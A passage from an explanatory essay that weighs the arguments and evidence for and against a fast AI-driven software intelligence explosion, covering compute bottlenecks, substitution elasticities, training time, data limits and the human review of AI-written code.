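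The rest comes from poor data. Companies seldom publish how much computing power they used, and benchmarks become too easy before they can show a long trend. Ho says that one of his studies assumed every company had equally good software at any one time, and that dropping this assumption could lower the estimated rate by up to a factor of nine.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from new ideas. An earlier study estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested the most important innovations of that period in small experiments and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations in the literature added less than another tenfold. Much of the remaining gain depended on scale. In one comparison that Ho describes, the Transformer was 6.3 times as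 efficient as an older design at a small scale and 26 times as efficient with 30 times the computing power.

If an algorithm's advantage grows with scale, some apparent software progress comes from buying more chips and would stop if the buying stopped. However, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that this finding can support either side of the debate about a software intelligence explosion, depending on the model's other assumptions. Ho thinks better training data also explains a large share of the gains. He points out that tenfold efficiency gains each year would make DeepSeek-V3 a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, although the two designs don't look that different.

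### Why proponents expect obstacles to fall quickly

Proponents argue that AI labour can grow faster than any human workforce ever has. A company can't hire and train ten times as many good researchers every year, but it can run more copies of a model by adding chips or by making the model run more efficiently, and the two gains multiply. Forethought estimated that the efficiency of running AI doubles about every six months, which is fourfold a year. If a company also quadrupled its chips each year, it could run 16 times as many copies of an equally capable model after one year and 256 times as many after two.

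Forethought notes that training a model takes far more computing power than running a copy of it, so the chips that trained a frontier model in early 2025 could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. It expected the number of copies to rise to many millions within a few years. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6% of its computing power. Epoch AI calculated that the memory in AI chips shipped through 2027 could simultaneously support between 33 million and 171 million agents based on frontier models.

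These figures are all numbers of AI copies, and one copy may not do as much work as one human researcher. Forethought itself gives an example in which AI has to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts. A proponent can reply that at 16-fold growth a year, AI labour would make up a thousandfold disadvantage in about two and a half years. The core of the argument from input growth is that even an obstacle as large as sceptics claim may not last long when the input that overcomes it is growing this fast.

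### What sceptics make of the same growth

The inputs have been multiplying for years, and sceptics ask how much progress this growth has produced. The best long-running measure of AI capabilities is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch estimates that it has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024, close to a straight line. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with a score of 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. The index began rising faster in 2024. Wiblin says progress has been two to three times as fast since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, though he adds that other ways of analysing the data show a smaller change.

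The index rises in a straight line only if the inputs grow exponentially. Whitfill and Cunningham count each doubling of training compute or algorithmic efficiency as 4.5 points. At that rate, fivefold annual growth in training compute would add about 10 points a year, and algorithms would have to become only about twice as efficient each year to keep the index on its line. But Ho observes that models improved over the last year without much growth in training compute. If it hadn't grown at all, algorithms would have had to become about nine times as efficient to keep the index on the same line. We therefore can't tell from the index how much of the recent progress would have happened with a fixed stock of chips.

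Sceptics argue that the straight line shows steady progress requires fast input growth. Wiblin takes short timelines seriously but notes, in the sceptics' favour, that Anthropic's research team grew from tens of people to thousands without radically speeding up its progress. A researcher also told him that some work that took a year during a doctorate a decade ago would now take an afternoon, largely because of shared code. This is loosely a 365-fold increase in productivity, yet the pace of progress stayed roughly constant over the decade. If problems get harder at this rate, AI labour may have to multiply every year just to keep the index rising at its current pace.

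The growth may also slow. Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written a series on AI and computing power, expects it to slow appreciably from 2027, according to a 2026 discussion of the series on the Effective Altruism Forum. Epoch AI gives a reason the growth of computing power in particular could slow within a few years. OpenAI and Anthropic had perhaps 15 to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their computing power every year while the world's total triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. After that, their computing power can grow only about as fast as the world's total.

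To keep up fourfold growth at that point, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, even as chips improve. Spending would rise from about $1 trillion in 2027 to more than $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to accelerate economic growth dramatically. Physical production is also a constraint. Wiblin reports that the number of machines that print advanced chips is growing by only about 20% a year, and Whitfill and Cunningham also mention electrical power.

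When this will happen is uncertain. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending at five large cloud companies would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year. But Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examined Anthropic's expansion and concluded that finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Anthropic's compute spending was still growing fourfold a year that autumn. A slowdown in spending would not stop progress, since even flat spending adds chips every year and researchers can still improve the software.

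### AI labour as a new input

Proponents of a fast takeoff have a good reply to the argument that steady past progress will continue. That progress came from chips, people and better algorithms, while AI labour was too small to matter. AI labour now adds to those inputs, and a small input that grows fast can change the total suddenly.

Suppose that human researchers do 100 units of work a year and AI does 1, and that human work grows 1.7-fold a year and AI work tenfold. If the two simply add up, the total grows 1.8-fold in the first year, 2.2-fold in the second, 3.8-fold in the third and 7.3-fold in the fourth. The total's growth rate starts near that of human work and moves towards that of AI work, even though neither of those rates changes. A forecast that extrapolated the first year's growth would therefore be far too low by the fourth.

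It's hard to say where OpenAI is in this sequence. The 3.1 agent days in August added about 31% to human labour if a day of agent time is worth a tenth of a researcher's day, but only about 3% if it is worth a hundredth.

The reply has two weaknesses. AI labour runs on chips that researchers could otherwise use for experiments, so it isn't entirely separate from the old inputs. Labour is also only one input to research, so adding more of it doesn't speed up progress in proportion. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that making researchers 1.6 times as productive makes overall AI progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

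### How long an obstacle lasts

Forecasters disagree about how quickly growing inputs would get a company past an obstacle. If getting past it requires N times as much of some input as the company has now, and that input grows g-fold each year, the company gets past it in log N ÷ log g years. OpenAI's staff is growing slightly faster than 1.5-fold a year and its computing power is growing fourfold, while tenfold growth is plausible for AI labour.

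| Extra input needed | Growth of 1.5 times a year | 4 times a year | 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.7 years | 1.7 years | 1 year |
| 100 times | 11.4 years | 3.3 years | 2 years |
| 1,000 times | 17 years | 5 years | 3 years |

If research inputs grow tenfold a year, an obstacle that takes a hundredfold increase in inputs to overcome delays progress by two years. Someone used to human research would expect a delay of more than a decade. Making the obstacle ten times larger adds only one more year, so proponents of a fast takeoff often care more about the growth rate than about the exact size of a bottleneck.

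The delays in the table are sensitive to three assumptions. The first is that growth continues at the same rate. If an input grows fourfold a year for two years and then only doubles each year, a hundredfold obstacle takes 4.6 years to overcome instead of 3.3. The second is that the amount of input needed stays fixed. If it doubles every year because ideas are getting harder to find, an input that grows fourfold a year gains on it only twofold a year, and the delay becomes 6.6 years. An input that grows 1.5-fold a year never catches up. The third is that the growth rate used is that of the input limiting research. If researchers are waiting for experiments to run, the relevant growth rate is that of computing power, however fast AI labour grows.

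More importantly, the calculation applies only to obstacles that more input can overcome. Sceptics often have in mind a maximum speed that research can't exceed, however much input a company adds. If the next step depends on the result of a training run, a hundred times as many AI researchers will still have to wait for it to finish. Philip Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, makes a general version of this argument in a report summarised in *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026). Standard growth models assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there are already. Trammell argues that there are limits to how far people or AI systems can divide research, coordinate the work and combine the results. These limits could delay or prevent an explosion, and if AI labour grew faster, research would only reach them sooner.

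## Whether computing power limits the speed-up

The most common sceptical objection is that a shortage of chips would limit the speed-up. Researchers can rarely tell from theory whether a new training method works, so they test it by training models, which takes computing power. A company that suddenly had a million AI researchers would have far more ideas to test but no more chips to test them on.

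Small, cheap tests can give misleading results. Epoch AI's Anson Ho reports that Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, described many improvements that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Ho adds that some ideas fail in small models but work in larger ones. Training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason step by step would probably have been a waste of time.

Proponents answer that a large AI workforce would waste fewer experiments and so keep up a much faster pace on the same chips. Sceptics reply that the pace wouldn't last, because each new idea takes more experiments to find than the last, so progress would slow again once a company was using its chips as well as it could. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calls this the best objection to a software intelligence explosion, although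 he ends up unconvinced by it.

### The production function and its ceiling

To put numbers on the objection, both sides borrow a formula that economists use for output made from two inputs, the production function with constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is the computing power available for research, and L is research labour, both human and AI. All three are multiples of their present values, so each equals 1 today. The weight α, between 0 and 1, gives the importance of computing power. If α is 0.5, 1% more computing power speeds up progress today by 0.5%, and so does 1% more labour. The parameter ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is above 1, labour and computing power are substitutes; if it is below 1, they are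 complements, and each is of little use without the other.

Suppose K stays at 1 while L grows without limit. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero and Y approaches a ceiling of α^(1/ρ). With equal weights and σ at 0.5, ρ is −1 and the ceiling is 2, so no number of AI researchers, however capable, could more than double today's pace. The table gives the pace as a multiple of today's, with equal weights and a fixed stock of chips.

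| Elasticity (σ) | ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.67 | −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | None |

Epoch AI's researchers used an elasticity of about 0.7, from a study of American manufacturing, and concluded that an explosion would end before software became ten times as efficient. The economic estimates Davidson knew of put ρ between −1.2 and −0.15, which would cap the speed-up at between about 2 and about 100 times.

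The ceilings also depend on α, the weight given to computing power. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates that computing power makes up 59% to 75% of OpenAI's research spending. In a competitive market, that share would equal α. Raising α from a half to two-thirds lowers the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.83 from 32 to 7.6.

The loop cannot keep accelerating if the pace of research has a ceiling. Once research effort stops growing, each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as long as the one before. At r = 1.2, where an unconstrained loop would accelerate, that is 1.8 times as long. Whitfill and Wu show that with σ below 1 and a fixed stock of chips, growth can be explosive only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Human researchers could then set off an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill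 and Wu consider fairly implausible.

At σ = 1 there is no ceiling, but labour counts only in proportion to its weight, 1 − α, so the loop accelerates if r × (1 − α) is above 1. With α at two-thirds, r would have to be above 3, and all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates are lower. They got one of these, an r of about 1, by assuming that software efficiency was tripling each year and dividing its growth by the growth of research inputs at OpenAI. Ho's later estimate of tenfold a year would raise r to 2, but with labour's weight at one-third the product is still only 0.67. If labour had the 60% weight that Greenblatt guessed, the same growth rates would give about 1.3, so forecasters who agree on every other number can still disagree about whether the loop accelerates.

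The formula also assumes that doubling both inputs doubles the pace of research, which makes an explosion look more likely. Trammell (2026) disputes this assumption in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, because two teams might duplicate each other's work.

### An estimate from four AI companies

Manufacturing is a poor guide to AI research, so Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from how AI companies responded as computing power became cheaper relative to staff. A company that can easily substitute computing power for staff will buy much more computing power per employee. If companies choose the cheapest mix of inputs for the research they want to do, σ is the percentage by which computing power per employee rises when wages rise 1% relative to the price of computing power.

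The data consist of 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Whitfill and Wu took headcounts from PitchBook, a business database, and the price of computing power from chip rental rates. They took wages from financial statements where they could and otherwise pieced them together from job adverts and salary websites.

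Their baseline estimate of σ was 2.58, which makes labour and computing power strong substitutes. Computing power had become much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies had bought so much more of it that staff made up a falling share of their costs. If the two inputs had been complements, cheaper computing power would have raised staff's share of costs.

But the baseline treats a given amount of computing power as equally useful whatever the size of the models. If researchers have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, each experiment needs more compute as models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version in which K is the number of frontier-scale experiments a company can run, calculated as its research compute divided by its training compute. This version gave σ = −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the theory, but the estimate is statistically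 indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The two results contradict each other because the same history is consistent with two explanations. As chips got cheaper and models got bigger, companies bought more computing power per employee. They may have been replacing people with chips, or they may have needed more chips per researcher because the models were bigger. Separating these explanations would require data from companies whose model sizes and chip prices changed differently, and four companies in a single decade provide very little of that variation.

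Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This fixes the number of frontier-scale experiments, even though the calculation is meant to show what happens when that number varies. In the second version, which adjusts for training compute, only headcount can then change with prices. The estimate near zero therefore shows mainly that headcount did not follow relative prices, which would also happen if companies were hiring as fast as they could.

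The baseline estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. When Whitfill and Wu used only data from 2020 onwards, σ fell to 1.49, with a wide margin of error. When they calculated the price of computing power differently, σ fell to 0.89, below the threshold. With equal weights, however, an elasticity of 0.89 implies a ceiling of more than 300 times today's pace, which would hardly matter early in an explosion.

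Readers found further problems in an earlier version, *Estimating the Substitutability between Compute and Cognitive Labor in AI Research*, which the two economists posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. One reader calculated that the method implies OpenAI's research compute was worth around $30 million for 2023 and 2024 together, although the company spent at least $1 billion in 2024 alone. The economists replied that an error of the same proportion every year would not bias σ. That is correct, but nobody outside the companies knows whether the proportion stayed the same.

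Another reader guessed that Anthropic would get 1.5 times the output from doubling its researchers but only 1.18 times from doubling its chips. Yet Anthropic spends more on chips. If the guess is even roughly right, companies are not choosing the cheapest mix of researchers and chips. The regression assumes that they are, and so does Ho and Whitfill's inference from spending to a two-thirds weight for computing power, so neither would be justified.

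Whitfill and Wu said on the forum that they would choose the frontier-experiments version if they had to, and that computing power could therefore be a major bottleneck. They reasoned that if the baseline were right, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the answer. They called this argument "far from airtight", since both versions could be wrong. Theorists still have not settled the matter. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for instance, cites their paper on the possible bottleneck but leaves experimental compute out of its own model.

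### Whether labour and computing power are in balance today

The ceilings in the table assume that extra labour and extra chips are equally valuable today. On the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, a commenter objected that this would be an astonishing coincidence, because computing power has grown so much faster than labour. Suppose a company had all of today's chips but only one employee, Bob, who has average ability and thinks ten times more slowly than other people. If Bob used the same formula with σ at 0.67 and made the same assumption about his own labour and chips, he would conclude that billions of superintelligent colleagues could only quadruple his pace. Real AI companies, staffed by humans, are already far more than four times as fast as Bob.

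History also supports this point. By the commenter's estimates, computing power for AI experiments grew about 100-million-fold in the 13 years after AlexNet, the image-recognition system that started the deep learning boom in 2012, while labour grew perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If the two are in balance now and σ is 0.67, then labour was so abundant relative to chips in 2012 that doubling the number of researchers would have sped up progress by only about 0.3%, which is very hard to believe. Setting σ to 1 avoids this problem, because the percentage speed-up from extra labour then no longer depends on how many chips there are.

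Davidson defended the assumption that researchers and chips are in balance today. He argued that AI companies pay enormous salaries for the best researchers, and those researchers constantly ask for more chips, so neither input can be close to worthless at the margin. But he accepted that the history is evidence against a low elasticity and said it moved him further towards a high one.

He also pointed out that the objection is much weaker if the experiments that matter are frontier-scale ones. The number of these a company can run has changed little, because models have grown along with the stock of chips. Labour may have grown only tenfold in a decade, after allowing for duplicated work and falling average quality. A change that small is compatible with an elasticity of 0.7.

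The commenter offered another thought experiment, in which a company has OpenAI's chips, but its staff all think ten times more slowly and its best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median employee. If that company would progress about ten times more slowly, it would be odd for staff who were better and faster than OpenAI's by a similar margin to bring no comparable gain. Davidson called this probably the strongest argument against the frontier version. A sceptic can still answer that the slow company would leave many of its chips idle, whereas OpenAI's researchers already want more than they have. The supply of chips could therefore have started to limit progress at roughly the present level of human ability. That would be a coincidence, but the complaints about a shortage of chips are some evidence for it.

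### Ways round the bottleneck

Davidson gives several reasons to expect a higher elasticity in AI research than in manufacturing. Some concern the quality of the economic estimates, most of which come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold. An intelligence explosion would multiply that ratio by thousands or more. The estimates also tend to measure what happens within a year or so. Over longer periods, firms reorganise production around whichever input is plentiful, and σ appears to be closer to 1. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks. These are good reasons to doubt that the speed-up has a ceiling as low as factory data suggest, but they don't show that the ceiling is high. AI researchers might also need experiments to find out which reorganisation works.

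His more direct arguments concern what a huge AI workforce would do with a fixed stock of chips.

**Smaller experiments.** A company could test ideas on small models and extrapolate to large ones, though this approach has a mixed record. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published rules for dividing a training budget between a larger model and more data. They had derived the rules partly from models that were too small, and the rules recommended too little data. DeepMind researchers corrected this in 2022 with the Chinchilla rules. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that training at a scale typical of 2023 would have taken 3.7 times as much computing power under the older rules as under the Chinchilla rules.

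Later studies traced this apparent failure of small experiments partly to mistakes such as leaving some of the model's parameters out of the count, which more careful researchers could have avoided without using more chips. Gundlach and colleagues also detected the Transformer's growing advantage over its predecessor using models with fewer than 30 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards. Their result supports Davidson's argument, but they already knew which design had won, and picking a future winner from hundreds of candidates would be harder.

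**Better choice of experiments.** Smarter researchers would have better ideas, design more informative tests and stop hopeless ones early. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The median guess was six times. The manufacturing estimates leave out this effect because they measure the value of more workers, not cleverer ones. Whitfill and Wu's estimate leaves it out too.

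However, eight guesses are weak evidence, and choosing experiments better can only eliminate waste. If one experiment in ten now teaches researchers something useful, perfect selection would give them ten times as many useful results, but after that the number of experiments would limit them again. Nobody has published the share of experiments that AI companies waste.

**More efficient code.** If better software halves the computing power that an experiment needs, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. Davidson uses this point to challenge the premise that one input stays fixed, which makes it his most important argument. If doubling software efficiency doubles both the AI workforce and the number of experiments, it also doubles research effort, whatever the elasticity. Progress then accelerates if r is above 1. In the discussion of *Estimating the Substitutability between Compute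 and Cognitive Labor in AI Research*, one author worked through a version of this argument and said it had changed their view.

It may still fail if efficiency improves faster in running AI researchers than in training experimental models. If σ is below 1, the slower improvement limits overall progress. Early gains in training were also modest. In 2025 Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve found changes that cut the training time of language models by 1%.

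The argument also fails if experiments have to grow along with the most capable models. A company that uses its efficiency gains to build more capable models then needs larger experiments to improve them, so it can't run more of them. Davidson replies that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen significantly over ten years, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. This is his best evidence against the objection, but it isn't conclusive, because the number of researchers and the total amount of computing power were both growing and could have compensated. A company could also hold its models at one level of capability for a while, make them more efficient, and then use the larger AI workforce this allows to develop more capable models.

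Davidson adds that a company needs only one way to improve its AI that doesn't depend heavily on computing power. It might generate better training data, for example, or write better software around a finished model. But he doesn't show that any of these methods would be enough to reach superintelligence.

Finally, Davidson thinks low ceilings on the speed-up are implausible in themselves. If the elasticity σ were 0.7, trillions of superintelligent researchers could not make software improve even six times as fast as it does today. After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited labour, he finds any ceiling below 10 times today's pace implausible, and any below 30 times somewhat implausible. He settles on a σ between 0.83 and 1. He acknowledges that a sceptic can disagree, because his view rests on judgement rather than measurement.

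Davidson also says that within his range the exact value of σ makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. The table suggests it matters sooner. With 1,000 times the labour, software improves 32 times as fast at σ = 1 but only 10 times as fast at σ = 0.83. Both speed-ups would be dramatic, but progress that takes four months at the faster rate would take about a year at the slower one.

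### How much algorithmic progress comes from scale

If much of the past gain from better software appeared only because companies trained larger models, a fixed stock of chips would slow progress even if AI researchers didn't need to run experiments.

In small-scale tests, Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from a modern Transformer one or a few at a time and measured how much more computing power it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. The gains also overlapped, so the complete set, including the switch to the Transformer, reduced the computing power needed by a factor of only 7.9, compared with 21.7 when the separate effects are multiplied together.

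In experiments with models of different sizes, the Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design grew with scale, while the later refinements tested helped about equally at every size. Extending these trends to the computing power typical of notable models in 2023 gave a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold since 2012. The Transformer contributed 352-fold, the Chinchilla rules 3.7-fold and everything else 2.6-fold. Measured logarithmically, 88% of the gain came from the first two, whose value depends on scale. For a small developer, algorithmic progress over the same decade may have raised efficiency only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from better hardware.

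Gundlach and colleagues also show that algorithms can appear to improve when nobody has discovered anything new. Suppose a company makes no further discoveries and trains ever larger Transformers of a current type. Its algorithms will appear to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, because the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows with scale, but they won't improve at all when compared with an ordinary Transformer. A forecaster who attributes the 63% to researchers will overestimate what more researchers could achieve.

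The extrapolation is the weak point, because the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 calculations and a typical notable model of 2023 used about 10^22. The trend therefore has to hold at about 100,000 times the scale tested, and a small error in its slope would change the totals considerably. The experiments also leave out better data and the later stages of training, where much recent progress has happened. The result also doesn't imply that progress would stop on a fixed stock of chips. A new design that improved on the Transformer as much as the Transformer improved on the LSTM would immediately bring a very large gain at today's scale. AI researchers would have to find it, though, and human researchers found one such design in the period that Gundlach and colleagues studied.

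Ho concludes that standard estimates of r contain two errors with opposite effects. They assume a rate of software progress that he considers too low, which makes r too low, and they attribute to research effort some progress that came from larger training runs, which makes r too high. On balance, he considers an explosion less likely than he did before. He thinks that if large improvements that need no extra scale were easy to find, people would already have found them, though he allows that a far more capable AI workforce might do better.

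Data could be an exception. If better data explains much of the recent progress, as Ho suspects, AI might improve itself largely by building better training environments. A reader of Epoch AI's newsletter replied that companies will already have spent tens of billions of dollars on such environments by the time AI can automate research, leaving few easy gains. Another reader noted that AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model both assume that computing power will limit experiments. Proponents and sceptics therefore agree that limited computing power will slow an explosion, but disagree about how much.

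Davidson and Ho make surprisingly similar forecasts. Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone will raise effective training compute by five orders of magnitude within a year. Ho, who leans towards strong bottlenecks, gives about 15% for nearly the same event.

To gain five orders of magnitude in one year, software would have to improve five times as fast as Ho's estimate of tenfold a year, or about 24 times as fast as Gundlach's much lower estimate of 1.6-fold a year. With an elasticity of 0.83 and a two-thirds weight for computing power, the speed-up could not exceed 7.6 times, which would be enough under Ho's estimate but not under Gundlach's. A forecaster who knew the elasticity exactly would still need to know how fast software improves today and how much of that improvement would continue without larger training runs.

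## Other limits: tasks AI cannot yet do, training time, data, review and deliberate pauses

A company with all the chips it wanted could still progress slowly if people had to do part of the research. Suppose AI makes 80% of the work 12 times faster and the rest no faster. In a project that used to take 100 days, the part people do still takes 20 days and the part AI speeds up takes just under 7, so the project goes 3.75 times faster overall. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so the speed-up can never be more than fivefold. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs on many processors.

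| Share of the work AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if AI is 12 times faster | Limit however fast AI becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.75 times | 5 times |
| 90% | 5.7 times | 10 times |
| 95% | 7.7 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 10.8 times | 100 times |

Once AI is fairly fast, giving it more of the work helps far more than making it faster. If AI does 80% of the work, making it 1,000 times faster instead of 12 raises the overall speed-up from 3.75 times to just under 5. If it stays 12 times faster but does 95% of the work, the overall speed-up is 7.7 times.

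This is also why AI can seem to transform people's jobs while speeding up their company much less. In October 2026, Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model guessed that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, a 12-fold gain on half of the company's work would make the company only about 1.8 times as fast.

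Proponents reply that the part AI can't do keeps shrinking, and so far it has. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a study of more than 100,000 software developers, suggests that early autocomplete tools helped only with writing code, while newer agents also help at later stages, such as preparing changes for review. According to figures cited in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of Anthropic's research and development work by August 2026.

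However, AI led only 26% of that work, and even there a person supervised it, corrected its course and approved the results. This human work doesn't speed up. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR also found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training, though METR saw signs that this might change soon.

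The last few tasks left to people matter most, because research can go ten times faster only if the part people do falls below a tenth of the original work, even if AI does the rest instantly. AI researchers disagree about how long this will take. Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, relays forecasts from an AI model's summary of a podcast. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, expected AI to make AI researchers ten times as productive in about two years. Charlie O'Neill expected it to take five to ten years, because it is hard to absorb information and decide which experiment to run next.

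### The time a training run takes

If a company spends three months on the research for a new model and three months training it, doing the research instantly would only double the pace. Training time also weakens the feedback loop, because AI can't use an improvement to itself until the improved model exists. In the earlier example with r at 1.2 and a first doubling of 3 months, ten doublings of software efficiency took about 19 months. If each doubling required a new three-month training run, and the runs had to happen one after another, ten doublings would take at least 30 months. Software would still become 16 times as efficient every year, but progress would no longer accelerate.

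Forethought replies that training runs can get shorter as algorithms become more efficient. But if a company uses an efficiency gain entirely to shorten a run on the same chips, the new model will be no better than the old one. Companies have mostly used such gains to train more capable models in about the same time. To get each generation sooner, a company would have to give up some of that added capability.

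Companies can also keep improving a model during the few months before the next big one is ready, without repeating its main training run. Forethought cites an analysis of techniques such as fine-tuning, better prompting and software tools built around a finished model. A single such innovation often improved performance in particular domains as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and occasionally as much as a hundredfold increase. Gains in one domain don't necessarily carry over to others.

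Training runs can also overlap. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models in July, August to September, and September to October 2026. New models can so arrive more often than the length of a run suggests, although a run can't use lessons from one that hasn't finished.

The outcomes that Davidson and Houlden simulated include ten years of progress in four months and three years of progress in twelve months. If each training run takes three months, developers can train four successive generations in a year but only one in four months. Training time is therefore a much stronger objection to the faster outcome.

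### Data and tasks that a machine can check

Better algorithms may not produce more capable AI if there is too little good data to learn from. Whitfill and Cunningham cite work on both sides, including a 2024 study in which Anson Ho and others argued that most algorithmic progress works by getting more out of the same data, which would make a shortage less of a problem. But Ho now suspects that better data explains much of the recent progress. If so, a shortage would matter more than the 2024 study implied.

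AI also learns best where a machine can check its answers. Lambert thinks current methods let AI solve problems that people know how to state, but that these methods don't carry over well to harder problems that a machine can only partly check. He considers the rapid progress in mathematics an exception.

AI research falls somewhere in between. A program can measure how well a model predicts text, and agents already tune small models to improve that score. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) objects that a better score doesn't always mean a more useful model. He says over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training is in gaining the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially without damaging the model's other abilities. An agent that quickly achieves most of the possible improvement on one benchmark may therefore have done only a small part of the work.

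A proponent can answer that more of AI research is checkable than it seems. A company can train a small model with and without a proposed change and reward the AI if the change helps. It can also reward AI for predicting the results of past experiments, which exercises some of the judgement that Lambert thinks AI lacks. Both methods depend on small experiments predicting the results of large ones, which they have done with mixed success.

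A shortage of checkable tasks might delay some milestones more than others. Whitfill and Cunningham distinguish narrow capabilities, such as finding more efficient algorithms, from the broad capabilities that most jobs require. AI could improve very quickly at the narrow capabilities but slowly at the broad ones. A Superhuman AI Researcher could then arrive early, long before AI that beats top experts at nearly everything, unless the automated researchers found a way to learn the other jobs from less data.

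In its investigation of Anthropic, METR saw no evidence of obstacles in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the work, and that METR wasn't confident in this conclusion. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the conclusion. In a separate note on why an acceleration might fizzle out, METR researchers (2026) said the evidence wasn't overwhelming for any of the reasons they considered. The lack of overwhelming evidence is a reason to take a fast takeoff seriously, but a weaker one than evidence that the obstacles are small.

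### Human review

AI can write code faster than people can read it. If a company requires a person to understand and approve every change, reading speed limits how fast development can go. Anthropic has predicted that human review will become the bottleneck if its staff can't keep up with Claude.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of finished code changes each engineer contributed per month. The firm put no limit on how much AI they could use. In April 2026, the average active developer wrote 44.3 changes, 2.09 times the monthly average of 21.2 in early 2025.

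AI caused only part of the increase. To isolate its effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, allowing for anything that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate was a gain of 1.46 times. Two other statistical methods put the average gain from adopting AI at only about 14% and 18%, and neither result was clearly different from zero. He and colleagues think those methods understate a benefit that grows as people get used to the tools. The changes got larger, so developers had not simply cut their work into smaller pieces to meet the target.

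The number of changes more than tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. If each change had needed as much human attention as before and reviewers' workloads had stayed the same, the firm could have handled only about 1.5 times as many changes. Instead, the load per reviewer doubled and AI took over much of the checking. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. About 21% of changes received a written comment from a person, down from about 39%.

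Human review was therefore a limit the firm could relax. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, so quality didn't suddenly collapse. However, this measure can miss security flaws and code that works today but will be hard to maintain.

The study by Demirer and colleagues is more favourable to the sceptics because it tracks finished software as well as code. They matched each developer who adopted AI with a similar developer from a year earlier. With autocomplete alone, developers saved sets of code changes about 40% more often. The increase was about 140% with interactive agents as well, and 180% with agents that work unattended. But developers worked on only 50% more projects and made only 30% more releases.

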